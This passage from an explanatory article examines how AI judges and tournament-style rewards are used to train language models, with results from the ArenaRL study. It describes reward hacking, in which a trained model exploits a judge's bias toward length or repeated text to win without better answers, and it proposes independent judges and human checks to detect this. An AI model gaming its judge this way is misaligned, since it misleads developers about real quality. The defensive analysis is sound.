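The seeded knockout almost matched the round robin overall with half the comparisons. But its advantage over designs that used fewer comparisons came entirely from one task, searching for nearby places, which had only 50 test requests. On the other tasks, comparing every answer with one baseline did just as well with a quarter of the round robin's comparisons. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably start with the single baseline.

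Increasing the group to 16 answers made more difference than the choice of tournament, raising the seeded knockout's win rate from 32.5% to 41.8%. Two standard algorithms that used direct scores as rewards reached only 16.4% and 17.2%, little or no better than the starting model. Zhang and colleagues argue that direct scores for similar answers are so close together that dividing by their small standard deviation mostly amplifies noise. Their test doesn't isolate that cause, because the pairwise judge also read the model's reasoning and tool use, while the direct judge saw only the final answers.

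### How training magnifies a judge's flaws

A bias that is harmless in a ranking can be harmful in training. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to an answer's log-odds of winning each time its length doubles. A chatbot whose answers are 20% longer than another's gains about 9 Elo points, which would rarely change a leaderboard. But a model trained on the judge's scores can learn to write answers eight times longer and gain 104 points without the answers getting any better.

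Win rates within a group don't limit how long answers grow, because the longest answer keeps its advantage even after all the answers have become longer. The penalty for drifting from the starting model slows this growth. Its coefficient was 0.001 for training Scientific Thinker, compared with 0.03 for training the judge.

This effect could be large. In Remeli and Hardt's experiment, adding repeated text shifted o3's choices by 52 percentage points when correctness didn't distinguish the answers. A model trained on those choices could learn to repeat text in its answers.

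Zhang and colleagues measured a similar failure when they used direct scores to train a model to write research reports. Before reinforcement learning, the model produced a usable final answer in only 32% of tests, often because it ran out of space. After training, that share fell to 17% with one algorithm and 21% with the other. The win rate, which counted only finished reports, rose from 16.7% to 25.2% with both algorithms. If unfinished reports are counted as losses, the model won about 5% of tests before training and 4–5% afterwards. A bias towards length may have caused the drop in usable answers, but the study didn't test that directly.

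With tournament rewards, the share of usable answers rose to 99% and the win rate to 64.3%. Pairwise rewards therefore don't always make such problems worse, and here they coincided with a large improvement. A pairwise judge can still have its own biases.

### Checks that the training judge can't provide

The most basic check is to use a second judge that played no part in training, preferably from a different model family. The developer can save the starting model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and have both judges compare each new version's answers with them. If the new versions' win rate rises from 60% to 80% according to the training judge but stays at 60% according to the second judge, the later training is probably exploiting the training judge's preferences. The developer should then stop training or return to an earlier version.

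The *ArenaRL* evaluation was only partly independent of training. Zhang and colleagues averaged the verdicts of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max, but Qwen3-Max had also supplied the training rewards. Reporting the win rates under each judge separately would have shown whether the gain was larger with Qwen3-Max.

The paper also reports 73.9% agreement between the AI and human verdicts, as evidence that the model hadn't simply learned the judge's preferences. Overall agreement can't establish that, because the disagreements could all be cases where the judge wrongly favoured the trained model. In that extreme case, a 41.8% win rate could correspond to about 16% with human judges, roughly where the model started. The true figure is probably much closer to 41.8%. Having people directly compare answers from before and after training would settle the question. About 200 comparisons would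 usually be enough to detect a true win rate of 60%.

Human comparisons are most useful for detecting biases that several AI judges share, since a second AI judge may reward the same long or confident answers. Developers can also track simple features throughout training, such as average length, repeated text and the share of unfinished answers, and read some outputs when one of these changes suddenly.

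When part of a task has answers that can be checked, checking them is a better guide than any judge. Programming tests could show whether the final solutions in *OpenDeepThink* worked, and GPQA could show whether highly rated answers in Co-Scientist were correct. Research ideas can't be tested this quickly, so a developer who trains a model to propose them would have to carry out a sample of the ideas. The sample should include ideas that the judge rated poorly, because otherwise the results can't show whether the ratings were useful.
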